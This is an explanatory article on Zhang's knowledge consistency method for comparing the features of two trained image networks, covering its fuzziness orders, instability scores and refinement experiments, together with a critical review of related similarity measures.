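# Knowledge consistency between neural networks: Quanshi Zhang's method for finding the features that networks share

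## What it means for two networks to share knowledge

Knowledge consistency is a method for finding out whether two neural networks trained for the same task, such as naming the species of a bird in a photograph, have learned the same things. It splits the internal numbers of one network into a part that can be reconstructed from the other network's internal numbers and a part that can't.

The idea comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Knowledge Isomorphism between Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2019) first set it out in August 2019. A revision in January 2020 changed "isomorphism" to "consistency". The paper appeared as a poster at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) under the title *Knowledge Consistency between Neural Networks and Beyond*, with Jing Wang as a fifth author. The new word fits better because an isomorphism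 in mathematics is an exact correspondence, and the first version already stated that no strict isomorphism exists between two networks.

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results on. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for a given input is that layer's *feature*. One layer in the 2019 experiments outputs a block of 14 × 14 × 256, or about 50,000 numbers, for every picture. Training adjusts the weights until the final answers match the labels in the training data, but nobody chooses what the features in the middle should be.

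The usual check on a trained network is test accuracy, the share of right answers on pictures not used in training. Accuracy doesn't show which features the network used. A network could recognize gulls by the shape of the beak or by the sea behind them and score equally well, as long as the test photographs also have sea in them. Liang and colleagues wanted to check the features themselves without extra human labels, so they proposed comparing the network with a second one. They reasoned that two networks that have both learned a task well from the same data should ideally end up with similar knowledge, even if their architectures differ.

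Comparing the features number by number does not work. Training starts from random weights, so the twelfth number in one network's feature has no particular relation to the twelfth number in the other's. The two features may not even have the same length.

### Features and knowledge

The paper therefore separates features from *knowledge*, defined as the visual concepts that a layer's feature encodes, whatever their numerical form. It calls knowledge in this sense "metaphysical", which is an odd word for something it later measures, but its toy example illustrates the distinction well.

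We can shuffle the output of one layer in a trained network, the feature x, by multiplying it by a permutation matrix P, which only reorders the entries of x. If we then replace the next layer's weights W with WP⁻¹, which undoes the shuffle, that layer computes WP⁻¹Px = Wx, as before, and every later number stays the same. The shuffled feature differs from the original at almost every position. Yet the two networks give the same answer to every possible picture, so any sensible definition has to count their knowledge as identical.

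Shuffling is the mildest case. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that the same cancellation works for any invertible matrix. For every network, there are therefore infinitely many other networks that produce the same outputs but whose feature values are different mixtures of the original values.

To get at what lies underneath, Liang and colleagues write the features of two networks A and B as sums:

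x_A = x̂_A + ε_A

x_B = x̂_B + ε_B

Here x̂_A and x̂_B are the consistent features, and ε_A and ε_B are the inconsistent ones (the paper's later equations write x^Δ for the inconsistent part). The method assumes that x̂_A can be computed from x̂_B and vice versa. This turns a vague question about concepts into a concrete one about prediction, which can be tested by training a small extra network. The test doesn't require locating "beak" or "wing" in either network, but it can only show that the shared part is predictable, not that it consists of concepts.

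### Why shared need not mean reliable

Zhang and his colleagues also assume that consistent features usually represent common and reliable knowledge, whereas inconsistent features "mainly represent unreliable knowledge or noises". If this is right, the method can be used to clean up a network by removing the features it does not share with a second network.

The decomposition does not show that shared knowledge is reliable, because two networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same errors from them. If every gull in the training set flies over water, both networks can learn to use water as a sign of gulls. Both networks' features would then represent water, so that part of each could be reconstructed from the other, and the method would classify it as reliable knowledge. Higher test accuracy would not rule out this error if the test photographs come from the same collection.

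Image networks share mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared which individual pictures people and convolutional networks (the standard image networks of the time) get wrong. The networks' errors were highly consistent with one another, more so than the errors of different people, and had very little in common with human errors. The study compared only final answers, so it does not prove that the networks' internal features share the same faults, but it is a reason not to assume by default that those faults are independent. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) similarly points out that if stronger models with more similar features all trained on the same data, they may just be better at picking up that dataset's quirks.

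The other half of the assumption is weaker still, because a feature that only one network has could be noise or could be something true that the other network failed to learn. Zhang and his coauthors accept this when one network is clearly better, since they then treat the strong network's inconsistent features as blind spots of the weak one. So calling a feature noise depends on a prior judgement about which network to trust.

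### Fuzziness orders

Since no exact correspondence exists, Liang and colleagues define several levels of consistency, which they call fuzziness orders. They write x̂_A = g_k(x_B), where g_k is a function that reconstructs A's feature from B's and the order k is the number of non-linear steps in it. At order 0 the function is linear, so every reconstructed number is a weighted sum of B's numbers. This is the strictest level, and the shuffled network meets it because a permutation is linear. The function may include one non-linear step at order 1, two at order 2, and so on.

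For example, suppose B's feature contains a number b that varies evenly between −1 and 1, and A's feature contains its absolute value |b|. The best-fitting straight line is flat, so a linear function of b can't capture any of the variation in |b|. One layer of ReLU, the common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is enough, because ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b) equals |b| exactly. A's number is therefore inconsistent with B's at order 0 and fully consistent at order 1.

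Zhang and his coauthors describe the non-linear steps as guessing, because B does not represent such a number directly and the reconstruction has to estimate it. They call k "just a rough approximation of the difficulty of guessing", since there is no standard way to quantify guessing. The approximation is indeed rough. A single non-linear layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, so order 1 with a very wide layer can be far more permissive than order 3 with narrow ones.

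Every choice of k involves a trade-off. A more flexible reconstruction finds more agreement, but some of that agreement may come from the reconstructing network's own computation. In the extreme case, if B's feature still holds enough detail to recover the photograph, a powerful enough reconstruction could rebuild the photograph, run a copy of network A on it and return A's feature perfectly. The features would then count as fully consistent, even though B had contributed only the pixels. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information (a measure that permits any invertible transformation) for much the same reason. In a network whose layers are all invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the information in the input.

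Even a linear map can fit any target on 1,000 pictures if the feature has 1,000 or more independent numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a similarity measure unchanged by any invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as the dataset has examples. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the same point about the current debate, calling convergence under such a permissive standard "near-trivial". Testing the map on new pictures helps a good deal with this problem, but not with the photograph-rebuilding problem, because the reconstruction works on new pictures too.

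### The measures that came before

Researchers had been comparing networks for several years by then. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched neurons across independently trained networks and found that only some features appeared reliably. Groups of neurons often covered the same small space of signals in each network but divided it differently among individual neurons.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) built on that observation. The method treats each neuron as the list of its outputs over a dataset. It keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each layer, finds the linear combinations in the two layers that correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations. In a demonstration with two small networks, the most active neurons looked quite different, but the aligned directions were nearly identical.

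A year later, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, also used linear combinations but found much less similarity between networks. They searched for a set of neurons in each network such that every neuron in either set is, within a fixed tolerance, a linear combination of the neurons in the other. In almost all convolutional layers, these matching sets were small. The two findings are compatible because SVCCA drops the weak directions before comparing networks, whereas neuron matching requires each set to reproduce the other's whole neurons.

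Kornblith and colleagues then tested the measures. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer network from different random starts and used each measure to find, for each layer, the most similar layer in another copy. This should be the layer in the same position. The best version of SVCCA identified the correct layer 15.1% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. Their own measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), reached 99.3%. CKA computes how similar each pair of pictures is within each network and compares the two tables of similarities, without mapping one feature onto the other.

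Liang and colleagues class SVCCA, CKA and neuron matching as order 0. They are right in the sense that none of these methods involves non-linear reconstruction, but the methods differ in ways the label doesn't show. CKA is unchanged only by rotation and uniform scaling. If two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear map can perfectly undo multiplying one of them by ten, yet CKA between the old and new pairs is only about 0.71. CKA is therefore stricter than order 0. Plain linear regression is the closest to order 0, and it picked the wrong layer more than half the time in the layer-matching test, so good linear reconstruction between two layers is weak evidence that they do the same job.

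Reconstruction produces actual features, while CKA produces only one score for a pair of layers. The 2019 method separates the shared part of a feature from the remainder, and a researcher can display either part as an image or train a classifier on it.

### Do networks converge at all?

Since 2024, much of the wider argument has been about the Platonic representation hypothesis. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. They argue that few representations can serve many tasks at once, that bigger models are better at finding the best one, and that deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence for certain learners in an idealized world where every kind of observation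 preserves all the information about the underlying events, though they acknowledge that pictures and captions don't do this.

Their main measure of agreement between two models is how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the models share. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. On Wikipedia pictures and their captions, better language models agreed more with vision models. This agreement rose only to 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether that is a lot.

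This claim is bolder than anything in the knowledge consistency paper, which compares networks trained for the same task, usually on the same dataset. Its evidence is also better, because a text model and an image model are less likely to share the quirks of one dataset. The hypothesis has also led to a practical method, described in Quanta Magazine and dating from summer 2025, that translates one language model's internal representations of sentences into another's. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

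Critics have questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA and similar scores rise with the width of a model even when two representations are unrelated. Taking the best score over all pairs of layers also inflates the scores of deep models, because they have more pairs. After they corrected for chance by shuffling which inputs go together, the trend toward global similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

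Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this similarity is strong. Neighbour agreement between one vision model and one language model was 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs, but fell to 0.008 with 15 million items to choose neighbours from. In a small collection, both models pick another car as the neighbour of a car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make. On this account, the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

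In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Architecture alone can evidently produce a lot of similarity, so a pair of untrained networks would be a natural control for knowledge consistency too. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar structure may reflect spurious correlation, and calls for evidence of how a representation functions in a task.

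The newest contribution, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), tries to explain the disagreement by ranking criteria of agreement by strength: one criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Fuzziness orders can be ranked this way, since a pair that agrees at order 0 also agrees at order 1. In Shi and colleagues' ranking, the Platonic hypothesis makes the strongest claim, that models agree on all distances, but its evidence comes from neighbour lists, which are among the weakest criteria. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports global convergence in the tree of shortest links that joins all the items, but Shi and colleagues find that about 88% of the shared links are also just nearest-neighbour pairs. They don't accept that the correction by Gröger and colleagues rules out global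 convergence either. The trend can vanish because the correction applies to a maximum over layers, and when they fixed the layer in advance, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

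## How the shared part of a feature is extracted and measured

To find the consistent part of a feature, Liang and colleagues take two trained networks, A and B, and train a small third network, g. It takes A's feature x for a picture, and training brings its output as close as possible to B's feature y (x* in the paper) for the same picture. The output of g is the consistent part of y, and the difference between y and that output is the inconsistent part. A and B stay frozen while g is trained. Training g requires no labels because its only target is y.

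### The reconstruction network

The equations assume that x and y have zero mean and unit variance. The network g has K + 1 blocks, where K is the highest fuzziness order (number of non-linear steps) it can use. The code for the paper, which nexuslrf published as *Knowledge Consistency*, uses three blocks by default, so K is 2.

The numbering runs backwards: the calculation starts at block K and ends at block 0. The starting block only applies a linear operation to x:

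h^(K) = W^(K) x

Each later block uses x again, together with the result of the block before it:

h^(k) = W^(k) [x + p^(k+1) ReLU(Σ_(k+1)^(−1/2) h^(k+1))]

The final result, h^(0), is g(x). Σ_(k+1) is a diagonal matrix that holds the variance of each number in h^(k+1), so the innermost step divides every number by its own standard deviation. After the ReLU step, the network multiplies the result by a single number, p^(k+1), adds x, and applies the weights W^(k), which have no constant term. Training sets the weights and the values of p.

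Because x enters at every block, it can reach the output by several routes, called branches. With K = 2, the branch of order 0 goes only through W^(0) and is linear. The branch of order 1 goes through W^(1), one ReLU layer and W^(0). The branch of order 2 goes through all three sets of weights and two ReLU layers.

This design is less flexible than an arbitrary network with the same number of non-linear steps. The network adds the output of each ReLU layer to x, so that layer has to be as wide as x. Without constant terms, doubling x always doubles the output. From a single input number b, g can therefore produce |b| but not b². g is still very flexible when the feature has 50,000 numbers. A wider source feature also gets a larger reconstruction network, so the test differs somewhat between layers of different sizes.

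### Why the penalty favours simple reconstructions

Training minimizes the following loss:

Loss = ‖g(x) − y‖² + λ [(p^(1))² + … + (p^(K))²]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the values of p, weighted by λ.

The order-0 branch does not pass through any p, so using it adds no penalty. The order-1 branch passes through p^(1), and the order-2 branch passes through both p^(1) and p^(2). If a linear function can reconstruct some part of y, the order-0 branch can do it with the same error as a higher branch and a lower penalty. A higher branch is only worth using if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. Without the penalty, the same linear content could go through any branch of g, and the split between orders would be arbitrary.

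Dividing by the standard deviation stops training from reducing the penalty on p^(1) without changing the reconstruction. Without the division, training could halve p^(1) and double W^(1). The ReLU output would double, so its product with p^(1) would stay the same, but the penalty would fall to a quarter. Repeating this would drive the penalty toward zero. With the division, doubling W^(1) also doubles the standard deviation of h^(1), so the normalized values don't change and halving p^(1) halves the branch's output.

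Liang and colleagues say only that p "roughly controls" how much a higher branch contributes. Their caution is justified because nothing normalizes W^(0). Enlarging W^(0) usually enlarges the linear branch too, which limits the problem. But if two numbers in x are nearly always equal, W^(0) can amplify their difference with little effect on the linear branch, because that difference is nearly always zero. A non-linear branch whose output differs between those two positions can then have a large effect even with a small p.

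### Splitting the output into parts

Reading off what each branch contributed takes one more step, because the branches pass through the same ReLU layers. For any one picture, a ReLU unit is either open, in which case it passes its number on unchanged, or closed, in which case it outputs zero. Liang and colleagues record these states in a diagonal matrix A^(k), with a 1 for each open unit and a 0 for each closed one. Multiplying by A^(k) then does exactly what the ReLU layer did for that picture. The whole of g becomes a chain of matrix multiplications, and the brackets can simply be multiplied out. For K = 2, the parts are:

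x^(0) = W^(0) x

x^(1) = W^(0) · p^(1) A^(1) Σ_(1)^(−1/2) W^(1) · x

x^(2) = W^(0) · p^(1) A^(1) Σ_(1)^(−1/2) W^(1) · p^(2) A^(2) Σ_(2)^(−1/2) W^(2) · x

The paper's equation 4 is the general version:

x^(k) = W^(0) (∏ p^(k′) A^(k′) Σ_(k′)^(−1/2) W^(k′)) x, with the product running from k′ = 1 to k

In words, the order-k part is what reaches the output if x enters at block k and then goes through the weights, the normalization, the recorded gates and the scaling factor of each block on the way down, and finally through W^(0). Together with the remainder, the parts add up to the target:

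y = x^(0) + x^(1) + … + x^(K) + x^Δ

The sum is exact for every picture, since x^Δ is just y − g(x).

The descriptions of the parts are less exact than their sum. The order-2 branch can affect x^(1), even though Liang and colleagues describe x^(k) as content that only the order-k branch represents. A^(1) records which numbers in h^(1) are positive, and h^(1) already includes the order-2 branch's output, so that branch can open or close a gate. x^(1) is also not purely non-linear. ReLU(v) equals v/2 + |v|/2, and the v/2 term is linear, so x^(1) includes some linear content unless other units cancel it.

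In a follow-up from Zhang's group, *Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020) avoided the shared gates and the penalty by training separate networks with 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and 97 ReLU layers to imitate a feature directly from the picture. They treated the difference between each network's output and that of the next shallower one as the part of the feature with that complexity. The proportions of these parts were similar when they changed the networks' width. However, this method addresses a different question, because its input is the picture rather than another network's feature.

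### A worked example

Suppose x and y are single numbers and there are only two pictures. Both x and y are 1 for the first picture and −1 for the second. Let K = 1, W^(0) = 0.8, W^(1) = 1 and p^(1) = 0.25. The values of h^(1) are 1 and −1, which have a variance of 1, so the normalization doesn't change them.

For the first picture, the ReLU unit is open and passes on 1. The output is 0.8 × (1 + 0.25 × 1) = 1, which matches the target. For the second picture, the unit receives −1 and closes, so the output is 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8, which misses the target by −0.2.

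| x | Target y | Order-0 part x^(0) | Order-1 part x^(1) | Remainder x^Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |

Training would not stop at these weights. The squared error averages 0.02, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.1 × 0.25² = 0.00625. Setting W^(0) to 1 and p^(1) to 0 reduces both the error and the penalty to zero. The whole target then counts as order 0, which is correct because y equals x.

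### Instability

Liang and colleagues turn the remainder into a single score, which they call the *instability* of learning:

instability = Var(x^Δ) / Var(y)

In the example, the remainder is 0 for one picture and −0.2 for the other, so its variance is 0.01. The target's variance is 1, so the instability is also 0.01. This is half the average squared error, because variance ignores a constant shift and the reconstruction is too high by 0.1 on average. Ignoring the shift is sensible, because a constant contains no information about which picture the network was given. However, the paper computes the variance around a single mean for all pictures and positions in the feature, so a shift that differs between positions still counts. Ren and colleagues later removed this problem by using a separate mean for each position.

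A score of 0 means that g reconstructed everything that varies. A network g that output nothing but zeros would score 1.

To measure instability, Liang and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on CUB200-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, with each photograph cropped to the bird. They used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, VGG-16, which has 13, and ResNet-34, which is deeper than both. In one test, the two networks started from different random weights but were trained on the same pictures. In the other, each network was trained on a different half of the training pictures.

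| Layer | Different starting weights | Different training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv4 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16, conv5-3 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 0.776 | 0.275 |

In both AlexNet and VGG-16, the later layer is less stable in each test. Liang and colleagues suggest overfitting as the reason. A deeper network can represent more complex patterns, so it needs more training pictures to learn the right ones. Without a huge dataset, networks that start from different weights may fit the same pictures in different ways.

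### How much of each feature is shared

The paper also reports the variance of each part for the networks with different starting weights. The last column below gives the remainder's variance as a share of the sum of all four variances.

| Layer | x^(0) | x^(1) | x^(2) | x^Δ | Remainder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv4 | 105.80 | 10.51 | 1.92 | 11.14 | 8.6% |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 424.67 | 73.73 | 43.69 | 71.37 | 11.6% |
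| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 1.06 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 12.2% |
| VGG-16, conv5-3 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 19.4% |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.75 | 77.7% |

The shares match the instability scores to within rounding. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the linear part alone accounts for between 69% and 82% of the feature. In ResNet-34 it accounts for 19%, and all three consistent parts together account for about 22%, so the paper's caption is wrong about this network in stating that most of the feature belongs to low-order consistent parts.

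The match is a little surprising because the definition divides by the variance of the whole feature, which equals the sum of the parts' variances only if the parts are uncorrelated. In the worked example, the parts are strongly correlated, and their variances of 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01 add up to 0.66, although the target's variance is 1. Dividing by the sum would give an instability of 0.015 instead of 0.01. Either the parts in the real networks are nearly uncorrelated, or the published scores use the sum as the denominator. The choice of denominator can't resolve the problem with the ResNet-34 result, but it could shift the smaller scores somewhat.

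### Does overfitting explain the ResNet result?

The score of 0.776 is so far from the others that it deserves some suspicion. A large remainder can mean that the two ResNet-34 networks learned largely different things, which is the obvious reading, or that g failed to find a reconstruction that exists. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure in their own method, where a network that is deep enough in theory to reproduce a feature does not do so in practice because training is imperfect.

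An easy control would be to reconstruct a network's feature from a shuffled copy of itself. A linear map can do this perfectly, so any remainder would come from how the reconstruction was trained. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), which predicts one network's visual concepts from another network's feature, includes a similar check. Predicting a network's concepts from its own feature worked well, and significantly better than from another network's.

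The test with different training pictures also fits poorly with the overfitting explanation. Each network had only half as many pictures, and the two networks had none in common, so overfitting should have been worse and instability higher. Instability did rise for AlexNet's conv5, from 0.116 to 0.155, but it barely changed for three other layers. For ResNet-34 it fell from 0.776 to 0.275, and the paper does not explain why. If the two networks started from the same weights, they might have stayed closer together, but then the other layers should have become more stable too.

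Chance is another possible explanation. The paper reports the first test as an average over all pairs of networks, but the code lists only two random seeds for the bird dataset, 0 and 5. If no other seeds were used, each score in that column comes from a single pair, and one bad training run could have produced the 0.776.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) provides better support for the general idea that overfitted networks diverge. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some groups learned the true labels, and others learned randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. The early layers were equally similar in both kinds of group, but the later layers were substantially more alike in the networks trained on true labels.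 The memorizing networks resembled one another no more than they resembled a network trained on the true labels.

Ren and colleagues found a related effect when they trained residual networks (the family that ResNet-34 belongs to) on random samples of CIFAR-10. Networks trained on more pictures always shared a larger proportion of their features with two reference networks trained on the full dataset. This is more direct evidence that data matters, although the experiment measured agreement with well-trained networks, not between two networks trained on equally limited data.

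Neither study shows that a bigger network has to be less stable. Morcos and colleagues found that wider networks, which have more filters per layer, converged to more similar features, and that the more similar networks were also more accurate. Liang and colleagues varied depth but changed the whole architecture along with it, so their scores can't isolate the effect of depth.

More recent results suggest that 0.776 is specific to that experiment. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds. On CIFAR-10, the reliability of individual numbers in the final feature across seeds rose from 0.005 before alignment to 0.902 after it, and the CKA similarity was 0.924. This shows that residual networks can agree closely despite different random starts. However, a reliability of 0.902 does not correspond to an instability of 0.098. These features are averages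 over all positions in the picture, which removes a lot of detail that g would have to reconstruct, and ten broad classes are easier to tell apart than 200 bird species.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* reports an average similarity on birds of about 0.89 between two networks fine-tuned with different seeds, and about 0.80 between networks with different pretraining methods. The first pair had the same pretraining, so they should agree more than networks trained from scratch on a small bird dataset. This fits equally well with the view that a shortage of data contributed to the ResNet-34 result and the view that starting weights matter.

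### The choice of λ

Liang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for most networks but to 8.0 for AlexNet features. They reasoned that AlexNet, as a shallow network, usually has many noisy features and therefore large inconsistent parts. Their results suggest the opposite, at least for two copies of the same architecture, since AlexNet has the lowest instability of the three architectures. The code differs from the paper, listing 8.0 for AlexNet only in the stability tests and 0.1 in the test comparing AlexNet with ResNet-34.

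A higher λ penalizes the non-linear branches more heavily, so it tends to shrink x^(1) and x^(2). Some of what they held moves to x^(0) if a linear function can reproduce it, and the rest goes into the remainder. If g trains perfectly, raising λ can never reduce the reconstruction error on the training pictures. The heavier penalty therefore can't explain why AlexNet looks stable, and the large gap between AlexNet and ResNet-34 still holds. But λ also affects the split between orders, so one can't conclude that AlexNet features are more or less linear than VGG-16 features when the penalty on non-linearity differed by a factor of 80.

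Even that factor is uncertain, because the effect of λ depends on the size of the reconstruction error, which grows with the scale of the feature. If all features had unit variance, as the equations assume, the penalty on AlexNet was 80 times as heavy. But the published variances add up to about 129 for AlexNet's conv4 and 1.3 for VGG-16's conv4-3. These look like the variances of the raw features, because the code uses a version of VGG-16 with batch normalization, which keeps a layer's values near unit variance, and AlexNet has nothing comparable. If g was also trained on raw features, the penalties for these two layers were about equally heavy, since 8.0 divided by 129 is 0.06 and 0.1 divided by 1.3 is 0.08. For AlexNet's conv5, where the variances add up to 613, the penalty would have been lighter than for VGG-16. Running every pair on normalized features at several values of λ would show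 which of the differences between orders are real.

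## Using shared features to diagnose and improve networks

Liang and colleagues suggested several uses for the split between consistent and inconsistent features. The most direct is to diagnose a network by comparing it with one that does much better at the same task. The parts of their features that don't match may show what the weaker network gets wrong.

### Blind spots and unreliable features

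A strong network's feature and a weak network's feature can each be used to reconstruct the other. A *blind spot* is a part of the strong network's feature that the weak network's feature cannot reconstruct, and an *unreliable feature* is a part of the weak network's feature that the strong network's feature cannot reconstruct. Both names assume, as the paper's appendix states, that strong networks "can encode true knowledge".

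For their test, Liang and colleagues used AlexNet as the weak network (56.97% accuracy on the bird photographs) and ResNet-34 as the strong one (73.09%). They compared AlexNet's last convolutional layer with the last ResNet-34 layer that has a 14 × 14 grid of positions, because the two grids are similar in size. When they displayed the features as images, AlexNet's mainly covered one part of the bird, which the caption calls the "hand" (presumably a misprint for "head"). They describe the unreliable part of the features as noise.

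Adding the blind spots raised accuracy by 16.1 points, and removing the unreliable features raised it from 60.3% to 65.6%. The paper's own equations suggest simpler explanations for both gains, so the results may be weaker than they look.

The first gain follows almost by definition. The blind spots are whatever is missing after g reconstructs ResNet-34's feature from AlexNet's, so adding them to the reconstruction gives exactly ResNet-34's feature. AlexNet contributes nothing to this sum, which would be the same even if g output only zeros. The resulting accuracy is 73.07 (56.97 plus 16.1), almost exactly ResNet-34's. The experiment mainly shows that ResNet-34's feature is stronger than AlexNet's.

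The second gain is less trivial, but g computes the "cleaned" AlexNet feature from ResNet-34's feature alone. Suppose that one number in AlexNet's feature should be 1 for birds with hooked beaks and −1 for other birds, but has the wrong sign for one picture in five, while a number in ResNet-34's feature is always right. AlexNet's number averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for hooked beaks and −0.6 for other beaks, so the best reconstruction is 0.6 times ResNet-34's number. This reconstruction has the right sign for every picture, so the accuracy of a classifier that uses the sign would improve from 80% to 100%. The improvement would come from ResNet-34 supplying the right answer wherever AlexNet was wrong, although it would look as if g had removed some noise.

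The cleaned feature isn't useful in practice either. Cleaning the feature of a new photograph requires running ResNet-34 on it, and ResNet-34 alone is more accurate than the cleaned AlexNet. The baseline of 60.3% is about three points above AlexNet's original accuracy of 56.97%, so removing features doesn't account for all of the increase to 65.6%.

Research on model stitching supports the same conclusion. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) reports that a network improves when it receives a feature from a network that is wider or was trained with more data or more passes through the data. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which joins large pretrained image models, the later layers of a relatively weak model, CLIP,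 performed well on features from a stronger model. When CLIP instead supplied features to the stronger model's later layers, the combination did better than CLIP but worse than the stronger model. One would therefore expect a gain from feeding ResNet-34's information into AlexNet's later layers, whether or not AlexNet's feature contained much noise.

The 2020 method does avoid one weakness of stitching. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitched networks can be very accurate even when the joined layers come from quite different depths. They suspect that the connecting layer finds a feature that differs from the one the later layers normally receive but works just as well. Liang and colleagues trained g to match the feature itself, not to raise accuracy, so a good score from g means that the features match.

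The diagnosis looks more convincing when the difference in knowledge is known in advance. Liang and colleagues trained one VGG-16 to name 320 kinds of bird and dog, and another only to tell birds from dogs. As expected, the first network's feature could reconstruct more of the second's than the other way round, though the paper's only evidence for this is the examples it displays.

### Refining a network with an equally good one

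If inconsistent features are mostly noise, removing them should help even when neither network is stronger. This is a better test than the AlexNet one because any improvement can't come from a stronger network's features. Liang and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the bird photographs, from different starting weights. They used network A's feature to reconstruct network B's, discarded the part that could not be reconstructed, and fine-tuned B's later layers on the reconstruction.

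| Accuracy (%) | Network A | Network B | x^(0) only | x^(0) + x^(1) | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 43.15 | 42.89 | 45.15 | 44.98 | 45.06 |
| VGG-16, conv5-2 | 43.15 | 42.89 | 44.48 | 44.22 | 44.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 34.74 | 35.00 | 38.16 | 38.45 | 38.23 |
| ResNet-34 | 31.05 | 30.46 | 31.49 | 31.76 | 31.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 29.98 | 31.15 | 30.40 | 31.77 | 31.84 |

Fourteen of the 15 refined scores beat both original networks, but the scores come from only four pairs of networks, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be. With all three consistent parts, the gain over the better original was 3.2 percentage points for ResNet-18, 0.9 for ResNet-34 and 0.7 for ResNet-50. The standard test set has 5,794 photographs, so an accuracy near 31% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the gains for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 could easily be due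 to chance. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

The non-linear parts made little difference. For VGG-16, the linear part alone did slightly better than the full reconstruction at both layers.

ResNet-34 reaches only about 31% accuracy in the refinement experiments, compared with 73.09% in the diagnosis experiment, most likely because the refinement experiments excluded pretraining on a larger dataset. They also excluded data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture. The bigger residual networks did worse than the smaller one, which is a common sign of overfitting. The method may help such networks only by reducing overfitting, and might not improve networks used in practice.

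### Removing irrelevant categories

The gains were larger when the original networks had learned more categories than the final task needed. In the VOC-animal test, Liang and colleagues trained two networks on the 20 object classes of Pascal VOC 2012, a standard set of everyday photographs, then used them to classify only six kinds of animal. For Mix-CUB and Mix-Dogs, they trained networks on 200 bird species and 120 dog breeds together, then built a classifier for only the birds or only the dogs. Each cell in the table below gives the accuracy of the better original network, followed by the accuracy with all three consistent parts.

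| Accuracy (%) | VOC-animal | Mix-CUB | Mix-Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, conv4-3 | 51.55 → 59.38 | 45.93 → 47.50 | 15.19 → 16.53 |
| VGG-16, conv5-2 | 51.55 → 60.18 | 45.93 → 46.65 | 15.19 → 16.70 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.65 → 53.52 | 32.02 → 38.02 | 14.28 → 16.17 |
| ResNet-34 | 39.42 → 49.98 | 30.91 → 33.98 | 12.96 → 14.21 |

ResNet-18's improvement of almost 16 points on the animals is too big to dismiss as chance, but the baseline was poor. Fine-tuning the original network only got to 38%, when guessing at random among six animals would be right 17% of the time.

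According to the paper, the remainder holds features of the other categories, so discarding it leaves a feature suited to the task. It is not obvious why the remainder would hold them, because both networks in Mix-CUB were also trained on dogs and so share dog features. If both networks have a number that helps to recognize dogs and also varies across bird pictures, g can reconstruct it, and it stays in the consistent part.

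The choice of pictures may matter more. For Mix-CUB, Liang and colleagues used only bird pictures to extract the consistent part, so the network g adapted to birds before the bird classifier was trained. The original features had no such step. Liang and colleagues describe the training of g as independent of the target task. It doesn't use the species labels, but someone must first separate the bird pictures from the dog pictures.

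### How fair are the comparisons?

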